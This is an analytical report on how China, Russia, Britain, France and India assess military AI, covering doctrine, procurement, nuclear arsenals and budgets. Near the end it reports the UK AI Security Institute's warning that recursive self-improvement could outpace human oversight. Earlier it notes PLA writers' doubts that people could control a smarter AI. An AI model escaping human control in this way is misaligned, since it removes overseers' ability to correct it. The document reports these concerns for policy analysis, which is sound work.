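Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, a sequence that Xi Jinping set out in 2020. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) explains how each step builds on the one before. Mechanization gives the army enough modern weapons to match other major forces. Informatization connects those weapons and collects data from them. Intelligentization uses AI to manage more data than people can handle and to automate some of the weapons.

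A destroyer with modern missiles, for example, is mechanized. It becomes informatized when it exchanges radar tracks with aircraft and satellites, and intelligentized when software combines those tracks, identifies which are real threats and proposes which ship should fire.

AI has little value on its own in this scheme, because the software needs sensor data to analyse and missiles to fire. The PLA's timetable is also long. It hopes to match or surpass the American armed forces by mid-century, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive.

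China's National Defense University, which trains the army's most senior commanders, gave intelligentized warfare more space in the 2020 edition of its main textbook, the *Science of Military Strategy*. Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, compared that edition with the 2017 one in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published by the Jamestown Foundation. According to its postscript, the textbook was revised partly because the form of warfare was shifting from informatization to intelligentization. A new passage describes the "intelligentized features" of today's wars as steadily more apparent, but the textbook still classes those wars as informatized. Most of the chapters on individual services now list intelligent equipment among the things to develop.

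Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls the 2020 edition a "decisive doctrinal turn", though he doubts that it will soon give China a decisive edge, partly because of American chip controls. Wuthnow considers it "not a fundamental rethinking" of Chinese strategy, and the book's structure supports this view. The new edition is only ten pages longer, and its single new chapter is about logistics. The book is also a teaching text, while the army's formal strategy, which its authors probably consulted, is secret.

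### What officers expect AI to do

Takagi's *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reviews more than 370 articles published in 2023 by *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper. The contributors expected AI to change sensing, command, unmanned weapons and "cognitive domain operations", the PLA's term for influencing how an enemy's leaders, soldiers and public think.

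Sensing and command are both part of the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, many of which were about making this chain faster. Military researchers are working to recognise radar jamming, sharpen underwater images and tell an attack drone from a decoy. Two writers from an air-defence brigade proposed software that would post a list of targets and assign each one to the weapon best placed to hit it, which they described in the terms Chinese taxi apps use for orders and dispatch.

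The PLA is especially drawn to software that recommends decisions because it distrusts its officers' judgement. It uses the term "five incapables" for their weaknesses in judging a situation, understanding what superiors intend, making decisions, deploying forces and coping with surprises. Still, it doesn't want to hand command to AI. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reports that *PLA Daily* said on New Year's Eve that AI should guide human decisions in battle, not replace them.

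Writers on unmanned weapons are bolder. Major General Zeng Haiqing imagines swarms of cheap drones, vehicles and submersibles that divide targets among themselves and overwhelm a defence. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology expect unmanned systems to equal crewed ones in number and then become the "main actors" in war. In January 2026 state television showed the university testing software that lets one person control more than 200 drones. But Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that PLA units were already using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate groups of machines, and found only conceptual discussions.

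Chinese theorists come closest to expecting victory without a battle when they discuss the cognitive domain. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) conclude in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA sees psychological warfare with AI as a decisive means of reaching political goals without open conflict. Taiwan is the obvious target, since Beijing wants the island's public to believe that resistance is futile. If Taiwan's 23 million people gave up without a fight, China would have won an enormous victory, but American nuclear forces would be unchanged.

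### A new stage of war or a decisive weapon?

Most of these writers assume that the enemy will have AI too. They study defences against hostile drones and radar, and they worry that an opponent could plant back doors in Chinese software or feed it false signals. Some fear that autonomous weapons will make the United States more willing to intervene abroad. Two PLA authors expect AI to "change the nature of the fog of war" without clearing it away. In the contest these writers describe, each side's advantages create new weaknesses for the other to attack.

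Others make stronger claims. In a 2019 article reported by The Washington Times (2019), Li Minghai of the National Defense University called AI a key "war-winning mechanism". Chinese officers routinely use the term 制胜机理, "mechanism of victory", for whatever explains why one side wins in a given kind of war, so the phrase is less dramatic than it sounds in English. In 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote of creating "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". Wang and colleagues believe that the PLA sees AI as a rare chance to leapfrog the United States.

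A generational gap can decide a battle, as when stealth aircraft meet an air force that cannot detect them, but it usually lasts only until the other side acquires its own next-generation weapons. Fu therefore aims for more than a modest improvement in Chinese forces, but much less than the ability to defeat another state's nuclear retaliation.

### The study of 140 articles

Chinese specialists have been more confident about AI than about their own army's use of it. The best evidence is a Lancaster University study, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. It covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that have both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in their titles, more than 800,000 characters of text. It combines a reading of every article with a software count of how often particular words appeared.

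These articles were written mainly by military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. They broadly agreed that AI would reshape military power, and the great majority wanted China to act urgently. Some described China's progress in military AI as "relatively lagging behind" and its use of AI in training as "relatively weak". Others ranked China behind the United States, Israel and Russia in practical applications. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. Interest rose sharply after the Pentagon announced a plan in late 2014 to keep its military lead through new technology, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the world's best Go players.

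Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University expressed the fear of falling behind most sharply. He wrote in 2016 that China could catch up in mechanization by buying equipment and in informatization through long effort, but that with intelligentization, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". Although this resembles the dominance doctrine, Hu's reason was that a war might come before China had time to close the gap, not that the leader's AI would keep improving itself.

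The sample is biased towards enthusiasts, since people who think AI unimportant rarely write articles about it. Engineers who work for defence companies also gain from telling the government that China is behind and must spend more. A few authors did object, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI and "maximized imagination" would harm the army's modernisation. The sample also ends in 2022, just as large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were becoming widely known.

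### Language models and the AGI article

PLA writers have since discussed large language models mostly as useful tools with known faults. They worry that a model will invent facts, or trap a commander in an "information cocoon" by hiding options that do not fit its patterns. They also complain that the army, which last fought a major war in 1979, lacks realistic data for training AI. People's Navy (2024), the navy's newspaper, told its readers to consider the limits of military AI as well as its importance.

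The tone grew more urgent after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. *PLA Daily* called it the first war in which armed forces had used AI throughout operations, from intelligence to assessing the results of strikes. It said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt the technology faster, according to Liu in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. It drew this lesson about adoption from a campaign that AI had improved but that still depended on aircraft and missiles.

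Hu had returned to the subject in *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2025, this time with a colleague, Rong Ming. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) uses the English abbreviation "AGI", which avoids the dispute over how to translate the Chinese term. Rong and Hu argue that AGI would disrupt war above all by speeding up scientific and technological progress, and they disagree with people who think that AI only improves existing weapons. They also argue that AGI could favour attackers so strongly that striking first became the best defence, and that a much weaker side "may have no opportunity to act at all". They conclude that learning to work with AGI and guarding against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike" must come first.

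This article contains much of the dominance doctrine, but not the expectation that a lead would last. Rong and Hu think that AGI would be easier to acquire than nuclear weapons and especially likely to spread. They ask whether it would be "the ultimate deterrent" but do not conclude that it would. They reason that AGI would frighten an enemy much less if people kept the authority to fire, but that giving machines this authority would mean handing over decisions about life and death. They also doubt that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, which is the central fear of the extinction doctrine.

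The article matters because Hu held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large-scale computer war game, and because the newspaper's editors check what they publish against the Party's positions. But it appeared on page seven, in a forum for ideas, and many of its boldest passages are questions. Its English translator found no follow-up in later PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models. Wang and colleagues, whose review covers the same months, found little discussion of uncontrolled AI or escalation. Rong and Hu's article shows that teachers at the PLA's top school have considered a decisive AI attack, but it does not show that the PLA plans on the assumption that one is coming.

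### What the army buys

Spending would be better evidence than articles, but China's defence budget does not show how much goes to AI. The government announces one total each March, about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion) in 2025. When its defence white papers have divided the total, they have used only three headings: personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. A tank and the software in a drone both count as equipment. The army can also benefit from AI research paid for by universities, state companies and civilian ministries, which would not appear in the defence total.

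*Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 contracts with a stated value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. Their value for May through December rose modestly, by an eighth, from 2023 to 2024.

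Large state-owned companies won the most valuable contracts. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. One of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation.

Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years and found none for a major weapons system. Most budgets were fairly small, and the PLA often wanted results within three to six months. The table compares examples from the two CSET studies with the ambitions in PLA writing.

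| Area | What PLA writers want | What the PLA requested or bought |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A single picture of land, sea, air, space and cyberspace | Sonar analysis, forecasts of underwater temperatures, software to combine satellite and drone data |
| Command | Software that matches targets to weapons | Tools to predict political unrest, a $5.1 million big-data system |
| Unmanned weapons | Swarms that fight with little human help | Drone simulators, a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once |
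| Cognitive domain | Political success without open conflict | A deepfake library in at least ten languages, models of how opinion spreads online |

The PLA's AI purchases are more modest than its writing about AI, but they suggest a similar view. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports the researchers' view that the PLA prefers quick, cheap experiments to waiting for a breakthrough. This approach is sensible for learning which of many possible improvements work, but it would be an odd way to prepare for a contest that one breakthrough might settle.

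The PLA's demand for AI has shifted somewhat from back-office work towards command. CSET earlier analysed 343 AI contracts from 2020 and found that the PLA bought command systems and automated targeting software less often than any other kind it studied. By 2023 and 2024, software to support commanders' decisions was a main theme of the PLA's requests. The PLA also asked for Nvidia and AMD chips and DeepSeek models, so, like the Pentagon, it relies on commercial companies for much of its AI.

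Some of the requests are relevant to nuclear retaliation. The PLA wanted AI that could recognise submarines by their sound, and a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system" that would use satellite measurements of the sea's height and temperature. A state that could track every American missile submarine would meet one of the hardest conditions for a disarming strike. But Probasco and colleagues connect these requests with the American submarines that might intervene in a war over Taiwan. Finding some of those in nearby seas would be very useful to China and much easier than finding all the missile submarines in the open ocean.

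These public contracting documents are good evidence of how the PLA is adopting ordinary AI, but they reveal little about its most secret work, because the PLA would not advertise for bidders on a secret project to build AGI. A request for bids also does not show that anyone delivered a working product.

### The growth of the nuclear arsenal

China is meanwhile building up its nuclear arsenal, which an AI would have to defeat to give a rival a decisive advantage. In its annual reports on the Chinese military, the Pentagon estimated that China had in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by the middle of 2024, and it forecast more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021, outside researchers found three new missile fields in commercial satellite images, with around 300 silos between them.

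The simplest explanation for China's tripling of its nuclear arsenal is that its leaders expect nuclear weapons to keep deterring other states. Few governments would triple an arsenal they thought AI would soon make useless.

The build-up could also be a hedge against better sensors and software. Much of China's older deterrent relied on mobile launchers that are hard to find, and these technologies could make them easier to locate. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of the warheads, 20 would survive from an arsenal of 200 and 100 from an arsenal of 1,000. Silos are easy to locate, but an attacker has to aim at least one weapon at each of them. The Pentagon also believes that China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads arrive.

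Building more warheads helps China if AI improves an attacker's odds, but it would help little if AI could disable China's nuclear command, because a thousand missiles that never receive an order to fire deter no better than two hundred. So even if AI was one of the reasons for the build-up, the build-up suggests that Beijing expects AI to weaken deterrence gradually rather than eliminate it.

Beijing has plenty of reasons besides AI to expand its nuclear arsenal. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and now plans Golden Dome, and a larger arsenal could get more warheads past those defences. It might also make Washington more cautious in a war over Taiwan. Xi wants a world-class military, and the United States and Russia each have several thousand warheads. The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. The silos were visibly under construction in 2021,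 so planning must have begun earlier, before ChatGPT and when Chinese specialists were mostly worried about falling behind in military AI. Rong and Hu, who did warn of an AGI surprise strike, recommended more study and closer oversight of AI, and did not mention building more warheads.

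## Russia

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever becomes the leader in artificial intelligence "will become the ruler of the world". No other leader of a nuclear power has stated so plainly the belief that AI confers a decisive strategic advantage. But Russia has spent very little on AI relative to its military spending, and even less by American or Chinese standards. Either Putin did not mean the statement literally, or something has kept him from acting on it.

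### What Putin told the schoolchildren

Putin was speaking at a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl on the first day of the school year, which more than a million pupils were expected to watch. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), the pupils had just seen videos about nuclear icebreakers, a new space launch centre and telemedicine. Putin opened by urging them to outdo Russia's competitors. He said that some countries had far more people and some had better technology, so Russia needed new advances to maintain its sovereignty.

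The remark about AI came later in the event. In the account by GantNews, Putin added that it would be better if no single "pair of hands" acquired a monopoly. If Russia came to lead in AI, it would share the technology with the rest of the world, as it does with nuclear technology. What Russia shares in that field is power stations. It sells reactors abroad, along with the fuel and engineers to run them, and keeps its warheads to itself. The comparison suits a valuable export that ties customers to the seller for decades. It doesn't suit a weapon for ruling the world, which no government would offer to share. (The promise was cheap, though, since Russia wasn't leading.)

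News reports made Putin's remark sound stronger. The Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler* (2017) opened by reporting that Putin thinks whoever reaches a breakthrough in AI will come to dominate the world. But in the quotation that followed, he spoke of a leader, not a breakthrough. A country can lead by having the most engineers and the busiest factories, without the sudden leap that the dominance doctrine depends on.

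Putin may also have been reacting to China, which a few weeks earlier had published its plan to lead the world in AI. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) cites the scholar Julian Nocetti for this interpretation. When Putin discussed war in the same lesson, he talked about drones and predicted that a country whose drones had all been destroyed would have to surrender.

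### From ruling the world to sovereignty

Putin repeated the claim in May 2019, at a meeting on the national AI strategy, but this time he said the ruler of the world would be whoever secured a monopoly in AI, rather than whoever led in it. This version is easier to defend, because a leader may be only slightly ahead of its rivals, while a monopoly leaves them with nothing. It also gives a country in Russia's position the more achievable aim of preventing a monopoly rather than winning the race.

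Putin has mostly kept to that aim. In November 2023 he said that the West must not be allowed an AI monopoly and promised a more ambitious strategy, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023). He objected on cultural grounds, saying that some Western search systems and models ignored or "cancelled" Russian language and culture. Two years later he called for a national task force on generative AI. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports that he considered home-grown models vital to Russian sovereignty because language models can influence the views of entire nations.

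In April 2026 Putin held a Kremlin meeting on AI and announced a commission to coordinate policy. He said that AI was fundamentally changing defence and security, but he said the same of education, healthcare and logistics (*Putin announced the establishment of a committee*, 2026). www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that he wanted Russians to carry out every stage of developing and training foundation models, without depending on foreign software libraries.

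Putin's statements in November 2026 are harder to reconcile. On 19 November, after meeting Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, he said that Russia had a "global advantage" in AI. RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России* (2026) does not explain what the advantage was. Together with his 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, the claim would imply that Russia was on its way to doing so, which is a good reason to treat both statements as rhetoric.

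A week later, Putin spoke at AI Journey, an annual conference run by the state-controlled bank Sberbank. RT's *Putin revela las claves para liderar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) reports that he said having even the latest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. He said a country that wants to lead must also get people and autonomous systems to work well together, and reorganise its management, production and economy to suit. This closely matches Jeffrey Ding's argument about diffusion.

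The Russian business outlet RBC reported this as a retraction, under the headline *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира»* (2026) ("Putin has revised his words about the 'ruler of the world'"). A smaller outlet, Infox, reported the opposite from the same conference. In *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026), Putin warns that the leading countries in AI will become rulers of the world, and reminds the audience that he said so ten years ago. The two reports may describe different parts of the event, a prepared speech and a looser conversation. They are also compatible if the country that rules is the one that adopts AI best. But Infox quotes only the reminder and paraphrases the claim itself, so RBC's version, which matches RT's longer account, is safer to rely on.

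According to Infox, Putin also warned that Russia must avoid a situation in which somebody abroad can press a button and everything stops working. He had already shown this fear of dependence in 2017, when he opened the lesson by talking about sovereignty. In March 2018 he told parliament that technological backwardness eventually leads to the loss of sovereignty. So he has largely kept the same belief but stopped using the most dramatic version of it.

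### Strategies and programmes

In October 2019, Russia adopted its national AI strategy, much of which Sberbank had drafted. The strategy is mainly about research, data, skills and economic growth, but it also discusses "universal (strong)" AI that could think and adapt as people do. It describes creating such AI as a difficult scientific problem whose solution could have both good and harmful consequences. It sets no date for solving the problem and creates no project to do so.

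The February 2024 revision added large generative models and stated that unfriendly states were restricting Russia's access to technology. It also set a target of at least one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) of computing power by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. Roughly 1,000 to 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips could supply that, depending on the precision of the calculations. The data centres in Guizhou alone have as much capacity as about 47,000 of these chips. Putin now wants another revision, with goals up to 2036, according to Izvestia's *Путин выступил на конференции* (2026).

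According to Puranen and Kukkola, Russian officials treated AI as a scientific and economic matter until 2020, when Putin argued that it was a military priority for countering American and NATO advantages. In 2021 the government named AI among the priorities of the state armaments programme that begins in 2027, and in 2022 the defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces. Russian diplomats have since summarised the concept at the UN as a set of principles that keep people responsible for the use of weapons, which suggests that it is a guide to handling equipment.

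The armaments programme is secret, but Putin discussed its priorities in June 2025. He said that special attention should go to the nuclear triad (the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry Russia's nuclear weapons), which he called the guarantee of Russian sovereignty. He has also cited sovereignty to explain why Russia needs its own language models.

Before 2022, some Russian military theorists argued that information superiority would decide future wars and that new information weapons could achieve effects similar to those of conventional or even nuclear arms, according to Puranen and Kukkola's study of Russian military journals. This was the closest the Russian debate came to expecting a decisive non-nuclear weapon, but it concerned manipulation, deception and networks more than AI. The armed forces did not plan on that basis and kept preparing for limited high-technology wars and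 for nuclear deterrence. After the invasion of Ukraine turned into a long war of artillery, trenches and drones, the theorists went back to studying how to win large conventional wars.

### What Russia spends

The clearest public figure for planned government spending on AI is the budget of the federal project on artificial intelligence, roughly 30 billion roubles for 2021 to 2024, or about $100 million a year.

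Russia's budget does not list the cost of the war in Ukraine separately, but the war must account for most of the rise in national defence spending, from about 3.6 trillion roubles in 2021 to a planned 13.5 trillion in 2025. The plan for 2026 was 12.9 trillion, or about 35 billion roubles a day, which is more than Russia planned to spend on its main civilian AI project over four years.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that Russia spent $8.1 billion on nuclear forces in 2024, about eighty times the annual cost of the AI project but far less than the cost of the war. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Russia's total military spending that year at $149 billion.

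These comparisons understate Russian spending on AI, perhaps by a lot. Sberbank and the technology company Yandex fund the country's leading language models themselves, and the defence ministry's work on AI falls in the secret part of the budget. Even if the true figure were ten times as large, it would be about $1 billion a year, an eighth of the estimate for nuclear forces.

### AI in the war in Ukraine

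Russia's most important military use of AI is guiding drones. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. Jamming can cut the radio link, which often fails anyway in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. With machine vision, the pilot marks a target while the link still works, and an onboard computer then recognises the target in each new image and steers the drone towards it.

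In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a drone Russia had been using in the Sumy region. It navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground, so it doesn't need satellite navigation, and it can search for targets by itself. Its computer was a Chinese board built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module sold for robots and smart cameras. Ukrainian investigators have also found Nvidia modules in the Lancet attack drone and in some versions of the long-range Geran.

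Sanctions forbid these sales, but a module that costs a few hundred dollars and fits in a pocket is easy to smuggle. Russian factories cannot make anything comparable. Developers on both sides also adapt object-recognition models that anyone can download. At the end of 2024 Putin told the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI. Russia has not yet achieved the sovereign AI that Putin wants, because the AI it uses in battle depends on foreign parts.

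Ukraine has this kind of AI too. Ukrainian companies sell similar guidance kits, and in 2025 the American-German company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 of them. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported that year that autonomous guidance could raise the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80. Needing a quarter as many drones to destroy a vehicle is very valuable to an army, but both sides are fitting these devices, and after nearly five years of war neither has used AI to break the other's defence.

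Optical fibre, like AI guidance, can counter jamming, but it requires no AI. In 2024 Russian units began flying drones that trail a thin fibre, which carries the video and cannot be jammed. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but Ukraine soon copied the idea.

Russia also reorganised its forces around drones. Its Unmanned Systems Forces became a separate branch in 2025, more than a year after Ukraine created its own. Much of the new branch's reputation comes from Rubikon, a centre that trains elite crews and sends them to hunt Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles. Rubikon's results depend as much on training and choice of targets as on software, which supports the view that adoption matters more than invention. At AI Journey in 2026, Putin said that AI could become a still more powerful tool in human hands, including in the military sphere (RT's *Путин: ИИ может стать ещё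 более мощным орудием*, 2026), a view that fits the army's experience with drones.

### Too poor to compete, or protected by its arsenal?

Putin may have believed all along that the leader in AI will dominate, but Russia can't afford to compete. Amazon plans to invest about $200 billion in 2026, a third more than Russia spent on its armed forces in 2024. Sanctions block large purchases of advanced chips, and many programmers left the country after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia could not have produced a laboratory to rival OpenAI by reallocating its budget.

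Poverty does not explain why Russia spent such a small share of its money on AI. A government that found an extra ten trillion roubles a year for a war could have found a few hundred billion for computers. If Russia's leaders believed that advanced AI would confer a decisive advantage but that they could not get it first, they could also have taken cheaper precautions, such as gathering the country's scarce chips and researchers into one project or pressing for international limits on how powerful an AI anyone may build. Putin did not announce a commission to coordinate AI policy until 2026. He has responded to the prospect of a foreign monopoly with Russian models and partnerships, including an alliance on AI among the BRICS group of emerging economies, which he announced in December 2024 (Profile's *Искусственный интеллект в России*, 2024). At the United Nations, Russia has voted against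 resolutions on military AI. Russia may be secretly spying on American laboratories or planning to sabotage them, so it remains possible that Putin believes in a decisive advantage but lacks the money to compete for it. But he would then have neglected most of the steps he could afford.

The other explanation is that Putin trusts Russia's nuclear arsenal to offset any rival's lead in AI. As long as Russia can retaliate after a first strike, an opponent with better AI still can't dictate to it. In March 2018, six months after the open lesson, he used his annual address to parliament to present a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Russia announced successful tests of both in October 2025. It has also kept Perimeter, a Soviet system for transmitting launch orders even if an attack has killed the country's leaders. These choices suggest that Russia worries about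 a disarming strike and thinks more nuclear technology will prevent one.

Putin's complaints about AI fit this explanation too. He worries about foreign models that shape what Russians think, foreign suppliers who can switch off Russian systems, and AI-enabled cyberattacks, against which he called for strong measures in November 2026 (Haberler's *Putin, Moskova'da AI sahipliğinin dünyaya hükmetmeyi garantilemediğini söyledi*, 2026). Nuclear weapons are little use against any of these threats. He has said much less in public about AI that could find Russia's submarines or disable its missiles, which should worry him most if he held the strong belief.

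That silence could be deliberate, since a leader who doubted his deterrent would be unlikely to say so. Russia also did not build its new nuclear weapons because of AI. Putin justified them in 2018 as a response to the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences, and Russia would probably be modernising its arsenal even without AI. Trust in the arsenal is still the better of the two explanations, because it accounts for what Russia buys as well as what it doesn't. There may also have been little gap between Putin's words and Russia's actions to explain. His 2017 remark was a striking thing to say to teenagers about choosing a career, but no Russian strategy or budget published since then has treated it as a forecast.

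## Britain, France and India: nuclear powers behind the leaders in AI

The United States and China can each hope to gain a decisive strategic advantage before the other. Britain, France and India have little hope of gaining one, because none of the leading AI developers is owned in any of the three countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. If the three governments believed that another country would soon be able to dominate all its rivals, they would expect to be dominated themselves and should be acting alarmed.

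Britain, France and India should also be alarmed sooner than Russia, because an AI advantage too small to disarm Russia might be enough to disarm one of them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 France had 290 nuclear warheads, Britain 225 and India 180, while Russia had more than 4,000 available to its forces. Britain's deterrent relies entirely on four submarines, and at least one is always at sea. When only one is at sea, an attacker who could find and sink it and hit the other three in port could destroy the whole force. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent works only if enough of it survives an attack.

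Britain publishes the most detailed figures. *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) sets out £297.7 billion of spending over four years, including £300 million across four lines labelled as AI. France's military programming law provides €413 billion for 2024 to 2030, of which ministers expected about €2 billion to go to AI and about 13 per cent to nuclear forces. India's defence ministry set aside ₹1 billion (about $12 million) a year for its AI project agency. The ministry does not publish its nuclear spending, so the nuclear figure below is an estimate for 2024 by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

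| State and period | Money labelled as AI | Share of defence budget | Nuclear forces | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2026–30 | £0.3 billion | 0.1% | £63.6 billion | 21% |
| France, 2024–30 | about €2 billion | 0.5% | about €54 billion | 13% |
| India, 2025–26 | ₹1 billion | 0.015% | about ₹220 billion | 3% |

The true AI shares must be higher, because armed forces buy much of their AI inside other equipment. British ministers expect to spend far more on AI than is labelled as AI in the budget. Adding £1.8 billion for a targeting network and just over £5 billion for drones and other autonomous systems raises the British share to about 2.4 per cent, though much of that money would pay for hardware. Britain would still spend roughly nine times as much on its nuclear forces. The AI lines in the Pentagon's request, excluding drones, came to 3.4 per cent of its budget.

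### Britain's targeting web and its submarines

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 is Britain's ten-year plan for its armed forces. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) explains that "tempo dominance", the idea that the side that learns and adapts fastest wins, recurs throughout the review. Pete Hegseth made almost the same argument to the Pentagon seven months later, and both versions assume that the enemy keeps learning too.

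Britain's main military AI programme follows from this idea. The Digital Targeting Web is meant to connect every sensor to every weapon through shared software. If a satellite spotted a threat, for instance, a commander could choose to disable it with an F-35, a drone or a cyberattack. The Ministry of Defence put the investment at more than £1 billion in *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*. The Stack quotes the ministry's promise that the web will give Britain "a decisive advantage". The ministry was describing faster strikes on a battlefield, although the phrase resembles Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage".

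*UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that British commandos tested a first version of the web in Norway, and that an air vice-marshal promised an "incremental uplift" by the end of 2026. The government plans to bring the web to full capability between 2030 and 2035, when it expects to spend at least £17 billion on the web and its underlying networks. This slow timetable suggests that the government does not expect a rival to gain a decisive lead this decade.

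The four labelled budget lines are small and mostly practical. Taskforce RAID, a team that reports directly to the head of the armed forces, has £100 million to speed up planning, coordinate drone swarms, combine intelligence and make sense of radio signals. Another £80 million goes to software for army commanders and £20 million to processing data from underwater surveillance. The last £100 million is for Project FRONTIER and other efforts to prepare for "Transformational AI".

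The plan does not define transformational AI, but the term usually means AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so someone in the ministry is thinking about effects beyond better targeting. Project FRONTIER is the closest thing in the British budget to preparation for a rival's breakthrough. But it also supplies everyday software that helps staff make decisions, and its £100 million over four years is about 0.03 per cent of the budget.

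The British government has dropped its plans for a new destroyer and a new frigate, and intends to replace its present air-defence destroyers with a mixture of crewed ships and uncrewed vessels carrying missiles and radars. Navies rarely give up such ships willingly. Ministers cited the cost of large crewed ships and lessons from the war in Ukraine, which are both good reasons to buy drones regardless of one's views on superintelligence.

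Britain will spend over £20 billion more on its nuclear forces in the next four years than in the previous four. That increase alone is more than sixty times the money labelled for AI. Four new Dreadnought submarines will enter service from the early 2030s. The government wants to start defining their successor, a deterrent for the second half of the century, within this Parliament, before the first Dreadnought has gone to sea.

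The same government is building Atlantic Bastion, a network of drones and sensors, to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. British planners therefore know that detection is improving, but they evidently don't expect it to improve enough for an enemy to find the one submarine on which Britain's deterrent depends.

The plan omits the most sensitive capabilities. It also leaves some of the money for 2030 to 2035 unallocated so that the armed forces can buy technology that hasn't been invented yet. Britain could therefore change course more easily than its submarine orders suggest. The first annual update, due by July 2027, will show whether it has begun to do so.

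### Burnham's warning about self-improving AI

In early 2026, British ministers described AI as a contest between nations. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026), the technology secretary said that Britain was "in a race for the future". Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, told a military audience in April that countries pull ahead when they master the "defining currency of their age". She added that a lead in one technology can bring a lead in the next, and that AI would make armed forces far more powerful within a few years.

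Some of this resembles the dominance doctrine, but Kendall's examples of past currencies were navies, railways and power grids. Many countries had railways and power grids at the same time, and those that built and used the most gained the most. Her aims were also modest for someone facing a rival's supremacy. She wanted Britain to depend less on others and become an "indispensable partner" to them. A new fund, Sovereign AI, would put £500 million into British companies. She also called proposals to pause AI a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests, arguing that other nations would exploit the technology at Britain's expense.

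By November Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, was emphasising a different danger. He had received a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has tested these models since November 2023 in areas that matter to national security. When the government gave the institute its present name in 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

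The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. The institute judged that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems.

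Burnham read parts of the letter aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

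- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

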